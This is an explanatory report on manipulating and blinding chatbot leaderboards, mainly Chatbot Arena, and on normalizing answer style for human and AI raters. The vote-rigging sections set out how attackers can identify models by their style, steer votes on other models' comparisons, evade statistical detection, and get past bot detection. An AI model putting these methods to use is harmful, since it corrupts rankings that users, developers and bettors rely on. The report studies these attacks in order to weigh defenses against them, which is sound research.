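The attacker would probably cast more votes than the reported 3,127. That figure is close to the number of comparisons that include Claude, so it seems to leave out votes cast when the detector wrongly identifies Claude. About 203,000 of those comparisons would not include Claude, and at a 5% error rate the detector would wrongly identify it in about 10,000 of them. Including these, the attacker would cast about 13,000 votes, most of them for other models.

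Zhao and colleagues estimated how far a given share of dishonest votes would move a model. They used about 55,000 real votes on 64 models and assumed that dishonest voters had judged 10% of the comparisons, choosing the target model whenever it appeared. Llama-2-7B rose from 21st to 17th, Mistral 7B from 36th to 29th, and Llama-2-13B from 39th to 28th. The three models together appeared in less than a tenth of the comparisons, so their rises presumably took fewer than 550 dishonest votes combined.

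Some of that movement may be chance. When the researchers replaced 10% of the votes with random ones, as careless voters might cast, one of the three models rose five places and another fell five. With only 1% dishonest votes, Llama-2-7B dropped two places, although those votes favored it. The gains with 10% dishonest votes are more convincing because all three models rose, by up to 11 places.

### Votes on other models

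Steering only the comparisons that include the target model is slow, because most of the comparisons an attacker sees don't include it. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, calculated that with over 190 models on the site, only about 1% of new comparisons would include a particular one. They found that votes on the other 99% can also change the target's ranking.

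This follows from the way the Bradley-Terry fit links models through shared opponents. Suppose a target, T, has only met model B and won 45% of the votes, which puts T 35 points behind B. Model B has also split 1,000 votes equally with model A, so A and B have the same score and T ranks below both. An attacker then adds 112 votes for B against A, which puts B slightly more than 35 points ahead of A. T's record against B has not changed, so T is still 35 points behind B, but it now ranks above A despite receiving no new votes.

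On a real leaderboard, each model has been compared with many others, and a vote between two of them has a much smaller effect on a third. To use these small effects, Min and colleagues wrote a program that identifies both models in every comparison and then picks the vote that helps the target most. They tested one version that calculates the effect of each vote from Arena's full voting records and another that needs only the published scores.

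Their main simulations used about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, with 20,000 steered votes added. When the attacker knew every model's name, steering only the target's comparisons raised it by four places on average, and steering all comparisons raised it by about ten. Further simulations followed one model that started in 92nd place:

| Condition | Places gained by steering only the target's comparisons | All comparisons, with full records | All comparisons, with published scores only |
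|---|---|---|---|
| Models identified in 90% of comparisons | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Models identified in 50% of comparisons | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Target appears 30% as often as usual | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Target never appears | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Other people add 100,000 votes | 4 | 10 | 8 |

The last two rows matter most for defense. A site could not stop this kind of steering by withholding the target model from suspicious visitors, and many honest votes reduced the gain only slightly.

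In a more realistic test, the attacker had to identify the models from their answers. Min and colleagues trained a classifier on answers from 25 models. It was right 79% of the time on new prompts, compared with 4% for guessing, and it correctly identified the model for 22 to 30 of every 30 answers taken from the Arena site itself. They ran the attack on a smaller leaderboard made from about 23,000 English votes, where four target models rose by an average of about five places with the full records and about three with the published scores. This is stronger evidence than the main simulation that the method would work in practice, but a small leaderboard is easier to move than the real one.

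### Ranks that depend on a few votes

A rank can depend on very few votes when two models have nearly the same score. Researchers at MIT examined 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes and found that removing two of them changed which model came first. This is a worst case, because they searched for the most influential votes. Removing two random votes would almost never change the leader. An attacker can't delete votes, but a few extra votes for the second model would also have overturned so small a lead.

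Scores at the top are still close. Gemini 4 Argon was seven points behind the leader in November 2026 and had about 20,800 votes a week earlier. If it won 50% to 60% of its decisive votes against models of similar strength, it would need roughly 430 to 510 extra wins to close the gap. That is within the range of the 2024 simulations, although the whole leaderboard now has several times as many votes.

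Steered votes move a model's score most when the model is new and has few other votes. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, allows a model onto the leaderboard once its score is stable, which takes at least 1,000 votes. For a model that has won half of its decisive votes against equally strong opponents, 50 steered votes would add about 17 points after 1,000 decisive votes, but less than one point after 20,000.

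Recently added models may also appear more often, so an attacker may spend less time waiting for one. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the earlier April version of its policy, mentions sampling new and leading models more often. The current version omits that example but still lets Arena adjust how often each model appears.

Arena now publishes a rank spread next to each rank, showing the best and worst places a model could have within the margins of error. Readers who check the spread will give little weight to a lead that depends on two votes, but headlines and bets usually depend on the rank itself. Readers also can't detect steering from either the spread or the margins.

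### Motives and reported attempts

A high rank is useful publicity for a developer. Zhao and colleagues point out that Google's chief scientist cited Chatbot Arena when he announced the success of a new model. The audience has since grown, and Arena (2026) reported more than 10 million monthly users in June.

Developers can also improve their rank in permitted ways, which reduces the temptation to cheat. They can tune a model to voters' tastes, as Meta did for its experimental Llama 4 entry, or test several versions under codenames and release the one that does best. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena promised to state explicitly that all developers may test several versions, and its current policy does so. Critics consider this unfair, but the votes can still be honest.

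Betting also gives individuals a motive to steer votes. Mousterou (2025) described a market on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, for which AI model would top Chatbot Arena's ranking on 31 January 2025. On 3 January, the odds implied an 83% chance for Gemini and 13% for ChatGPT. A 1,000-dollar bet on ChatGPT that day would have paid about 7,700 dollars if it won. Someone with such a bet would need to change the ranking only on the day the market closed.

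There appears to be no confirmed case of anyone changing Arena's ranking this way. In a January 2025 note in the paper by Huang and colleagues, Arena said it was not aware of any attempts. Members of Arena's team co-wrote the paper, so they knew what such an attack would look like. But the paper also describes attackers whose votes would pass as normal, so Arena could have missed a careful attacker.

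An anonymous forum user claimed to have used automated votes to influence a betting market on the ranking. Other users put the profit at 10,000 to 15,000 dollars. Arena's team answered that it had protections against such votes, and the original post later disappeared. Some readers objected that Arena had not said whether it blocked those particular votes. Outsiders cannot check either account without the voting records.

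In the best-documented test on the live site, on 13 October 2024, Zhao and colleagues used a program to send 100 prompts to Chatbot Arena and vote on the answers. The program got past the site's bot detection. It voted "tie" every time to avoid favoring any model. The site accepted these votes, but Arena may have removed them before calculating the ranking. A fifth of the answers came from the Yi-Lightning models, released two days later, so an attacker promoting those models would have found them in far more than 1% of comparisons.

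### Defenses and their limits

Since July 2025, Arena has used a language model to find conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity. It discards the votes from those conversations, which make up less than 4% of all votes. Most of these users may just be curious. The filter works against direct questions, but not against an attacker who recognizes models by their style.

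Arena also limits how many votes it counts from any very common prompt, which removes around 10% of votes. This makes it harder to reuse a few prompts known to reveal the target.

Other defenses aim to make an attack expensive. Huang and colleagues estimate the cost as

cost = accounts × price per account + actions × price per action + cost of the detector

On a site without defenses, one account could perform any number of actions (comparisons or votes) almost for free, so only the detector would cost anything. The researchers estimated that cost at $440 at most, based on 200 prompts and up to $2.20 per prompt to collect 50 answers from each of 30 models. Arena has always had some defenses, so this estimate never applied to an attack on the real site.

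Requiring people to log in raises the price per account, and limiting votes per account raises the number of accounts an attacker needs. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, raises the price per action. Suppose an account costs one dollar and allows 50 actions, and each action costs one cent. Moving Claude from fifth to first, which takes 206,000 comparisons, would then require 4,120 accounts and cost about 6,200 dollars. That might deter someone with a small bet, but a company that has spent millions on a model could easily afford it.

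These measures also affect honest voters. Most people can log in with an email or social media account they already have, but some may ask different questions once they are no longer anonymous. A strict limit on votes would affect few visitors, because the average person in the simulation data cast only 3.5 votes.

A rule that every prompt must be new would add little to the cost of an attack. Min and colleagues found that a classifier trained on one set of prompts also worked on others, so an attacker could train it once and use it on any number of new prompts. If the attacker instead had to train a new classifier for each prompt, at $2.20 each, the same attack would cost more than $450,000.

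Statistical tests look for people who vote unusually. Huang and colleagues start from the probability that an ordinary voter would have cast each of a person's votes and calculate

T = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability of the first vote, p₂ that of the second, and so on. Ten votes with a probability of 60% each give a T of about 10, and ten with a probability of 20% each give about 32. The site flags anyone whose T is higher than that of 99% of simulated ordinary voters.

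The test caught simulated attackers who voted at random when the target was absent, but those who followed the public ranking in these comparisons easily avoided detection. Min and colleagues got a similar result for the attack that uses the full records to steer every comparison. When the attacker made about 20% of the votes look ordinary, the detection rate fell to 20% and the attack kept more than 85% of its effect. The version that uses only published scores was hard to detect even without this disguise.

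The test can also flag honest voters. A 1% threshold applied to all 477,322 people in the simulation data would flag nearly 4,800 ordinary voters by chance. It would also tend to flag people with unusual but sincere tastes, and removing their votes would tilt the ranking too far toward majority opinion.

To catch attackers who copy the public ranking, Huang and colleagues propose publishing slightly altered scores and keeping the true ones secret. Anyone whose votes followed the altered ranking more closely than the true one would stand out. In the paper's simulation, altering the scores more improved detection but made the published ranking less accurate.

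That trade-off would be difficult on today's leaderboard. If Arena altered each score at random by about five points, the top two models in November would have swapped places about one time in six. Yet a seven-point change in the gap between two models shifts the expected vote share by only one percentage point, which takes about 20,000 votes to detect reliably. A test that combines many pairs of models would need fewer votes, but an attacker could also spread the votes over many accounts.

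Altering the scores would also conflict with releasing the votes, because anyone with the votes can calculate the true scores. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which Arena has since replaced, promised to release all the votes behind the public ranking from July 2025 so that others could reproduce it. An attacker could also use those votes for the stronger version of the attack by Min and colleagues. The current policy promises only a fraction of the data, which makes both the calculation and the attack harder but also limits what outside researchers can check.

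Another option is to discard surprising votes regardless of who casts them. Min and colleagues removed every vote for the weaker model in pairs where past results gave the stronger one more than a 70% chance of winning. The model that had risen nine or ten places under a looser rule still rose six or seven. A serious flaw in the rule is that it also discards legitimate votes. If one model really wins 75% of its votes against another, the filter removes the 25% it loses, making it appear to win every time.

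It is unclear which of these defenses Arena uses today. Its old policy mentioned concerns about Sybil attacks, in which one person operates many accounts, and plans for statistical methods and optional logins. The current policy covers how Arena lists, samples and tests models but has no section on dishonest voters, perhaps because Arena prefers not to tell attackers what it looks for. Even a complete set of defenses would have limits. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a wealthy attacker could hire many people to vote, which no login or CAPTCHA would prevent.

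### Votes as training data

Arena also uses its votes to train software that judges models. Arena (2026) launched AutoEval on 30 July to give new models a score before enough people have voted on them. According to Arena, AutoEval uses a reward model trained on millions of votes from the site. The process has four steps:

1. Arena takes real prompts and answers from recent comparisons.
2. The new model answers the same prompts.
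3. The reward model scores both answers to each prompt and turns the difference into a probability that people would prefer the new model's answer.
4. Arena combines these artificial votes with human votes on the other models and calculates the new model's score as usual.

AutoEval produces a ranking in less than an hour. To test it, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. The resulting ranking correlated at more than 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. AutoEval picked the better model in over 90% of pairs more than 10 points apart, and in every pair more than 15 points apart.

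Steered votes could affect AutoEval in two ways. The calculation in the fourth step includes human votes on other models, so steering those votes could change the new model's score. Steered votes in the training data could also teach the reward model to favor the target model's style, which might raise the scores of any new model that writes the same way.

The second effect would probably be small for an attack as large as the simulated ones. The 3,127 votes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would make up about 0.1% of three million training votes, but about 6% of the votes on Claude's own answers, which could matter for phrases that only Claude uses. Arena's test would not detect this kind of bias if it affected human votes and AutoEval equally, because the two rankings would still agree.

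AutoEval might also help Arena find attacks. If a model's score from human votes rose far above its AutoEval score within a few days, Arena could check the recent votes for steering. The comparison would work only if the reward model had finished training before the attack began. A real change in voters' tastes could also produce the same gap.

Votes from the site can also shape new models directly. In October, Arena (2026) described training image generators on five million of these votes, which moved one, FLUX.2-dev, to second place on its live leaderboard. If Arena later discovers that some votes were dishonest, it can delete them and quickly recalculate a ranking, but a model trained on those votes keeps what it learned until someone retrains it.

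## Rewriting and reformatting answers to hide their source

Unlike style control, style normalization changes answers before raters see them, so that the answers share a layout, length or wording. The methods range from deleting a model's name to having another model rewrite every answer.

To test a method, researchers can check whether raters recognize the models less often, whether their votes change, and whether the new votes agree better with an independent measure of quality, such as questions with known answers. The last check matters because an edit that hides the source may also make the answer worse.

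The table shows four methods applied to one invented example, in which two chatbots, Alder and Birch, answer the question "How long should I boil an egg so that the yolk sets?"

| Method | Alder's answer | Birch's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Great question! I'm Alder, and I'm happy to help. **Hard-boiled eggs** • **Time:** 10 minutes — start counting when the water boils • **Cooling:** 5 minutes in cold water. Would you like a recipe for egg salad? | About ten minutes for a medium egg, or twelve for a large one from the fridge. Cool it in cold water so that it stops cooking. |
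| Delete self-references | Great question! **Hard-boiled eggs** • **Time:** 10 minutes — start counting when the water boils • **Cooling:** 5 minutes in cold water. Would you like a recipe for egg salad? | Unchanged |
| Also strip markup | Great question! Hard-boiled eggs. Time: 10 minutes — start counting when the water boils. Cooling: 5 minutes in cold water. Would you like a recipe for egg salad? | Unchanged |
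| Ask both models for plain prose of at most 25 words | Great question! Boil the egg for 10 minutes — counting from when the water boils — then cool it for 5 minutes in cold water. | About ten minutes for a medium egg, or twelve for a large one from the fridge. Then cool it in cold water. |
| Have one model rewrite the original answers | Boil the egg for 10 minutes after the water comes to a boil, then cool it in cold water for 5 minutes. | Boil the egg for 10 to 12 minutes, then cool it in cold water. |

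### Deleting names and stock phrases

Deleting the self-reference removes the only cue that a rater unfamiliar with Alder could use. A regular user might still recognize Alder by the cheerful greeting, bold labels, dash and closing offer that remain.

Many medical comparisons do little more than this. *Psychological support for depression and anxiety across chronic illness contexts* removed chatbot identifiers from three chatbots' answers and gave the answers random codes before two medically trained raters scored them. *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* removed only disclaimers and advice to see a professional from the chatbot's replies. Three oncologists and 20 cancer patients then rated those replies alongside physicians' replies.

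*Evaluating search-enabled large language model interfaces for mpox public health consultation* compared six chatbot services. The researchers removed names and recognizable platform features where they could, but acknowledge that the five raters might still have inferred the source from an answer's wording, structure or way of presenting references. They did not formally randomize the order of the six answers to each question. If the order stayed the same across questions, a rater who recognized a chatbot once could have identified it again by its position.

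Deleting stock phrases can also remove useful content, such as advice to see a doctor, which may be the most important sentence in a reply to a patient with a worrying symptom. The loss was larger in *Validation of the safety, empathy and utility of a large language model*, a study of Hazel, a chatbot for parents of autistic and neurodivergent children. Hazel tended to open by acknowledging the parent's difficulties and to close with encouragement or a question. To hide these habits, the researchers deleted the first and last one to three sentences of each of Hazel's replies before an evaluator compared them with human responses. This also made the replies more similar in length, but the evaluator could no longer judge Hazel's empathy fairly. Because the researchers cut only Hazel's replies, an abrupt opening could also have become a new clue to the source.

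No published experiment appears to compare raters' guesses or votes with and without such deletions. Deleting a stated name is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort and the name would identify the model to every rater. The case for deleting whole sentences is weaker without evidence that it makes raters less likely to recognize the model.

### Stripping markup

Markup is the formatting code that produces headings, bold text and lists. Removing it makes Alder's answer look more like Birch's, but "Time:" and "Cooling:" still read like list labels. It also makes Alder's answer worse, because Alder wrote those fragments to stand on separate lines. Birch's answer had no markup, so it is unchanged. Removing markup can therefore penalize a model for a layout that worked well before the edit.

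Software loses little from this change, as Sun and colleagues found. People may lose more, but no one seems to have measured how much.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested whether markup affects preferences. Soumik and a second annotator read 30 pairs of answers, each with the same content in markup and in plain prose, and chose the one they would prefer to read and use. They chose markup in 57% of the 60 judgments, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. One annotator chose it 63% of the time and the other 50%.

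The interval runs from 44% to 70%, or from a loss of about 42 Elo points to a gain of about 147, so the study can't show whether people prefer markup. The annotators agreed with each other on 53% of the pairs, close to what chance would produce. Soumik excluded a third annotator's results because that person chose the first answer in every pair.

Five AI judges compared the same pairs, and their rates of choosing markup ranged from 53% to 97%. Soumik concludes that four of the five have a bias that people do not share. This is plausible for the judge at 97%, even if the true human rate is at the top of its interval. The judge at 73% is only three points above that interval, and its own rate is also uncertain because it is based on 30 pairs. A larger human study would need only about 780 independent votes to have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 55% for markup.

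In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of human preference labels, the preferred answers had more markup than the rejected ones and were longer, by 8.7% on general prompts and 19.4% on programming prompts. The researchers suggest that longer answers may seem to contain more relevant information, and that headings and lists make an answer look better organized. These data can't establish that length or markup caused the preferences because, as with Arena's style coefficients, better answers may happen to have more of both.

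Soumik recommends making the format uniform before judging, especially for technical questions, because the AI judges favored markup most strongly on those. But Soumik notes that headings, lists and code blocks may be more useful in technical answers than in stories. If so, stripping markup would remove a real advantage in the cases where it changed the verdicts most.

A less damaging option is to give all answers the same structure. *Can AI Write MCQs?* put 50 exam questions for nursing students, some by ChatGPT and some by educators, into one template with the same numbering, font and answer layout. This suits exam questions, which need the same parts whoever writes them. Ordinary chat answers vary too much for a single template, because the list a recipe needs would be out of place in a condolence letter.

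### Giving every model the same instructions

A researcher can also control format before the models answer by telling them all to write short, plain prose. Alder then writes a complete sentence instead of fragments of a list, and its answer is about as long as Birch's. But it keeps its greeting and dashes, which the instruction doesn't forbid.

Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, measured a stylistic cue that can remain after markup is removed. Twelve models wrote essays on everyday topics, first freely and then with an instruction to use flowing prose and no markup. The instruction removed nearly all the markup, but some models kept using many em dashes.

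| Model | Em dashes per 1,000 words, no instruction | With instruction against markup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The instruction made GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 easier to tell apart by their dashes. Without it, either model would use two or three dashes in a 250-word answer. With it, GPT-4.1 would still average more than two, while Claude would use one in about every 20 such answers. Giving models the same instruction can therefore create a difference between them, because they follow it differently.

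In a separate run, Freeburg told four of the models not to use em dashes. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 used none, but GPT-4.1 still produced 3.86 per 1,000 words and DeepSeek V3 produced 1.57. A simple program could replace the remaining dashes. Listing every such habit in advance would be harder, and the list would soon be out of date, as the fall in em dash use from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 shows. Freeburg did not ask readers to identify the models, so the effect on human recognition is unknown.

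The best-known public test of this method followed the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. Some users complained that it was colder than its predecessor, GPT-4o, and an anonymous developer built a website where they could compare unlabeled answers from the two. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* reports that visitors chose 5, 10 or 20 rounds and saw at the end which model they had favored. The developer gave both models the same background instruction to write short answers without formatting, "because else its too easy to see which one is which."

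The instruction was a sensible precaution, since many visitors already had strong feelings about the two models. But VentureBeat's account includes only the results that users chose to post on social media, where a slight majority reported preferring GPT-5. People surprised by their result may have been more likely to post it. The account doesn't include a vote total, a test of whether users could recognize the models, or a comparison with answers written without the instruction.

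The instruction to be brief may also have favored one model. According to VentureBeat, people who used chatbots for emotional support or creative work often preferred GPT-4o's warmer and more expansive style. Brevity leaves less room for that style, so some visitors may have been choosing between versions of the models that they would never see in normal use.

The data supplier Surge AI ran another blind comparison of the two models and mentions no step to make their styles alike. Its 490 paid evaluators held 850 conversations on personal topics such as life advice and venting. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% ties. Surge AI calls this a clear preference, but a gap at least that large would arise about 13% of the time if evaluators had no preference.

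The two comparisons can't establish that plain formatting turned a win for GPT-4o into a win for GPT-5, because they also had different raters, prompts and ways of reporting results. The comments collected by Surge AI are more useful because they identify habits that a ban on formatting wouldn't remove. GPT-4o often praised the user, and GPT-5 often closed with an offer beginning "If you like, I can". Someone who had used both models for a week might recognize either one from these habits alone.

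In *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Khan (2026) instructed five models to answer 25 prompts in concise plain text, then removed model-specific formatting and stylistic markers "where possible". Each model then ranked all five answers to each prompt without seeing the models' names. Claude had the highest average score over five runs.

Khan did not measure the effect of the editing. That would have required ranking the unedited answers or testing whether the judges could still identify the models. Claude's lead may reflect better answers, a style that remained after editing, or a style that suits short plain text. Khan acknowledges that the common format may itself cause bias, since it can affect how the models express their answers.

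### Passing every answer through one rewriting model

In the last row of the example, a third model has rewritten both answers. The greeting, dash and closing offer are gone, and both answers now begin with "Boil the egg for". The main remaining difference is in content. Alder's answer explains when to start timing, and a person who knows that Alder always gives exact steps might notice this.

The rewriting has also damaged Birch's answer. The original gave ten minutes for medium eggs and twelve for large cold ones. The rewritten "10 to 12 minutes" is not wrong, but it leaves out which time applies to which eggs, and Birch could lose the vote because of that omission.

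The best evidence that rewriting can hide a source from people comes from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), which compared research proposals by experts in language technology with proposals by an AI system. All the proposals followed the same template, and a language model then rewrote them in one style. In a small test, expert judges could tell the AI ideas from the human ones only 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

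It is unclear how much of that was due to the rewriting, because Si and colleagues give no matching figure for the original proposals. The template alone may have made the proposals hard to tell apart, just as reviewers struggled to tell apart unedited urology abstracts. The test also compared human and AI authors, not two chatbots.

No published study appears to have collected human preference labels on the same pairs of chatbot answers before and after rewriting, so the effect of rewriting on votes is known only for AI judges, from studies of self-preference.

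Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had models judge their own answers against another model's. Self-preference was the win rate a model gave its own answers minus the win rate a panel of other AI models gave them. DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote both answers in the same "attractive" style. This cut self-preference by more than half in two Llama models, from 18.7 percentage points to 7.2 in a small one and from 3.3 to 1.4 in a larger one.

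Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested a much lighter change. Model judges compared one right and one wrong answer to reading questions. Another model replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. The judges then recognized their own answers less often and were less likely to choose their own wrong answers. Four judges from different developers became 3 to 7 percentage points more accurate on those pairs.

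A heavier change instead increased self-recognition and self-preference. In this test, the judge paraphrased its rival's answer so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Mahbub and Feng suggest that once the answers no longer differed in style, the judges picked the one whose content they agreed with.

The two studies are compatible, because they rewrote the answers differently. Chen, Wang and colleagues used an outside model to rewrite both answers, whereas Mahbub and Feng used the judge itself to rewrite one. An outside rewriter is better for human labeling, because if every answer were in the style of one of the competing models, raters could attribute them all to that model. Both studies found that some preference remained after the styles were alike.

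The effects on accuracy are mixed. A judge that chooses its own wrong answers less often has improved only if it does not also start rejecting its own correct ones. Across all pairs with one right answer, the two-word change made six of nine judges more accurate and three less accurate. The changes ranged from −2.8 to +5.4 percentage points, with an average gain of less than one point.

Researchers could test the same thing in people by collecting pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect, and showing half of the raters the original pairs and the other half rewritten versions. If raters chose the correct answer in 65% of votes on the original pairs, researchers would need about 1,400 votes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70% on the rewritten pairs.

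Researchers would also need to find out why votes changed, since rewriting affects recognition, style and content together. Mahbub and Feng gave the edited answers to judges that had written neither of them. Those judges changed their verdicts much less than judges that had written one of the answers, so damage to the answers could not explain most of the effect. A human version could compare a chatbot's regular users with people who had never used it.

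### Costs of rewriting

A rewriting model may correct mistakes without being asked. This helps the weaker chatbot more, because it has more mistakes to correct. If one chatbot makes errors in 20% of its answers and another in 10%, a rewriter that corrects half of those answers reduces the gap from ten percentage points to five. Instructing the model to preserve every claim, right or wrong, might prevent this, but the model may not follow the instruction reliably, so someone has to check the rewrites.

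The rewriter also has its own style. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that language models make human essays more alike when they revise them. Giving the models expert feedback on each draft reduced this effect but did not remove the concern. Similarity is the aim in blinding. The shared style need not be neutral, but it must not give either answer an advantage, so it becomes a problem when one of the models being compared already writes that way.

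If the rewriter tends to write short, direct sentences, as Birch does, it will change Birch's typical answers only slightly but edit Alder's much more heavily, with more chances for mistakes. Choosing a rewriter from a developer outside the comparison avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but its style can still be closer to one model's than the other's. Researchers could rewrite the answers with two different models and check whether raters' votes agree across the two versions. Chen, Wang and colleagues took a related precaution in their rewriting experiment by dropping DeepSeek-V3 from the panel of judges because it had rewritten the answers.

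The loss of useful style is harder to repair. Hazel's evaluator could not assess warmth after the researchers had deleted it, and a rewriter that flattens every answer would have the same effect. Rewriting would also hide faults of style. Surge AI's evaluators disliked bulleted lists in personal conversations, where they wanted an answer that sounded like a friend, and a chatbot that answers a grieving person with bullet points should lose votes for it.

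One solution is to collect two labels. Some raters would compare rewritten answers for accuracy and usefulness, and others would compare the originals as a reader would see them. Rewriting would make the source harder to recognize only for the first group. A difference between the two labels would include the value of good presentation as well as any identity bias, so it could not be used to measure the bias alone.

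Some answers can't be rewritten because their form is much of what the user asked for, as with a poem, a joke, a table or a list of three bullet points. Excluding these prompts would leave a ranking that covers only part of what people ask for. On a live site, every answer in a conversation would also have to be rewritten before visitors could read it.

Rewriting answers also complicates reward model training. If a developer attaches labels from rewritten answers to the original texts, some labels will not fit, because the rater never saw the original wording. Training on the rewritten texts avoids this mismatch, but the reward model would then learn almost nothing about headings, greetings or warmth. When it has to score a chatbot that uses them all, its scores for those features could be close to arbitrary.

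### Checking that the content survived

The most direct check is to list every claim in the original answer, mark each as kept, changed or missing in the rewritten version, and then list any new claims. Birch's egg answer makes four claims: ten minutes for a medium egg, twelve for a large cold one, cold water afterwards, and the reason for the cold water. The rewritten version keeps the advice about cold water, makes the two times vaguer and omits the reason.

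The checks should cover answers from every source, because rewriting distorts a ranking when it affects some sources more than others. In Si and colleagues' study, the first author checked that each rewritten human proposal kept all of its original content. This protected the human writers from losing ideas, but the paper does not describe the same check on the AI proposals. If the rewriter had made some of those clearer or more specific, a check of the human proposals would not have found it.

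Programs are easier to check because researchers can run them. In a second experiment, Mahbub and Feng had a model rewrite code in a different style and ran both versions on the same test cases. They discarded the 2% of rewritten programs whose results differed. Discarding programs is safe when failures are rare and spread evenly across models, but it would bias a comparison if one model's programs failed this check more often.

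Raters can also compare a sample of answers in both forms. Mahbub and Feng hired 30 annotators to compare 500 answers before and after the two-word change. Five annotators judged each pair in random order without knowing which version was the original, and the 2,500 judgments showed no detectable difference in quality. If the judgments are independent, the margin of error is about two percentage points, so the test would have detected most differences of practical importance. A full rewrite would need its own test, since this one covered only a change of two words.

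Small checks can give false reassurance. If a checker finds no damage in 50 rewritten answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. If the rewriter spoils 6% of one model's answers, and half of those would otherwise have won, the model's win rate falls by three percentage points. That is as much as its rival gained from recognition in the earlier example of two equally good models. Checking 300 answers and finding no damage would lower the upper limit to about 1% and the possible loss to half a point.

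## Screening raters and checking whether blinding held

Rewriting an answer can damage it, but some precautions don't require changing the text. A researcher can control the names and order that raters see, choose raters who are unlikely to favor a model, and ask raters afterwards who they think wrote each answer.

### Names, order and raters without a stake

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe such a procedure in *SIPO*. Their raters compared images and videos, but the same steps work for text. Twelve people judged 200 pairs. None had helped develop the models or knew details that would reveal which was which. The interface used neutral names such as "Model A" and "Model B" and randomized which output appeared on the left in each pair. The researchers also shuffled the order of the pairs, discarded responses from anyone who picked the same side almost every time, and never revealed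 the models' identities.

Randomizing which model's answer comes first protects against raters who favor a position, like the annotator in Soumik's study who chose the first answer in every pair. If one model's answers always came first, that model would win all of this annotator's votes. With random order, the votes split about evenly between the models.

Neutral names work best if the software reassigns them for each pair. Suppose "Model A" is always the same chatbot, and a rater has a 5% chance of recognizing it in each pair. After 20 pairs, there is a 64% chance that she has recognized it at least once, and from then on she knows the source of every answer with that name. If the names are reassigned for each pair, recognizing the chatbot once affects only one vote. Yang and colleagues' description doesn't make clear whether each letter stayed with the same model.

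Many of the studies in earlier sections hid the names and randomized the order, but few asked raters to guess the source. Yang and colleagues' protocol does not include this question either. Medical researchers also report blinding incompletely. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* examined 52 trials, 18 of which relied on ratings by assessors or clinicians. All 18 reported that the assessors did not know which treatment each patient had received, but five did not explain how they concealed it.

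### Showing names after the vote

Arena reveals the models' names after each vote, which rewards volunteers' curiosity but also gives them feedback from which they can learn each model's style. Organizers of scientific conferences must similarly decide when to reveal authors' names to reviewers who judge papers without seeing them. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (Le Goues, Brun and colleagues, 2017) compared three computer science conferences held in 2016. ASE revealed the names to each reviewer after the initial review, OOPSLA before the committee met, and PLDI only for accepted papers.

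PLDI's chair argued for keeping rejected papers anonymous because authors often resubmit them to another conference, where some of the same people may review them. One committee member, however, valued learning who was working on what. That knowledge also makes a reviewer better at guessing authors the next time.

On a leaderboard, a voter may see the same model again within minutes. A site could wait until the end of a session to show the models' names, as the website for comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4o did. Visitors would still learn which model they had preferred, but they could not easily match each name to an answer they had just read. Paid raters don't need to see the names at all.

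Hiding the names would not stop people from learning a chatbot's style at work. Frequent chatbot users in Russell and colleagues' study recognized AI articles without feedback during the test. To measure how much Arena's feedback adds to this learning, the site could show names to a random half of its voters and occasionally ask everyone for a guess. If accuracy were 55% without feedback and 60% with it, about 1,500 independent guesses in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

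### Whether to exclude frequent chatbot users

Before hiring raters, a researcher can ask which chatbots they use, how often, and for what. The purpose matters because, in Russell and colleagues' study, people who used chatbots only for tasks other than writing did no better than chance.

Screening questions should not reveal which models the raters will compare. PLDI's chair had a similar problem when checking for conflicts of interest, because asking a reviewer about a paper's authors would have identified them. The chair sent each reviewer a list that mixed possible conflicts with randomly chosen authors. A questionnaire for raters could include many chatbots not in the comparison.

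A recognition pretest directly measures how well candidates can identify a model from its answers. A candidate might see 40 pairs of answers and say which answer in each pair came from a particular chatbot, with a score of 26 or more counting as recognition. About 4% of people who were only guessing would reach that score. The test would catch about 99% of those who are right 80% of the time but miss roughly two-thirds of those who are right 60% of the time, so a pretest this short reliably finds only the strongest recognizers.

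Testing whether candidates can recognize models also makes them think about which model wrote each answer, which may affect their later votes. Researchers can instead run the test after labeling and analyze the strongest recognizers' votes separately. If the test comes first, they should at least not tell candidates which guesses were right.

The people most likely to recognize AI text may also be the best judges of it. The frequent AI users in Russell and colleagues' study noticed formulaic structure and a lack of originality, which affect quality as well as reveal the source. Excluding such raters would also remove many of the people whose preferences a chatbot is meant to satisfy. But the study did not test whether frequent users judged quality better than the other readers, so it is uncertain how much would be lost by excluding them.

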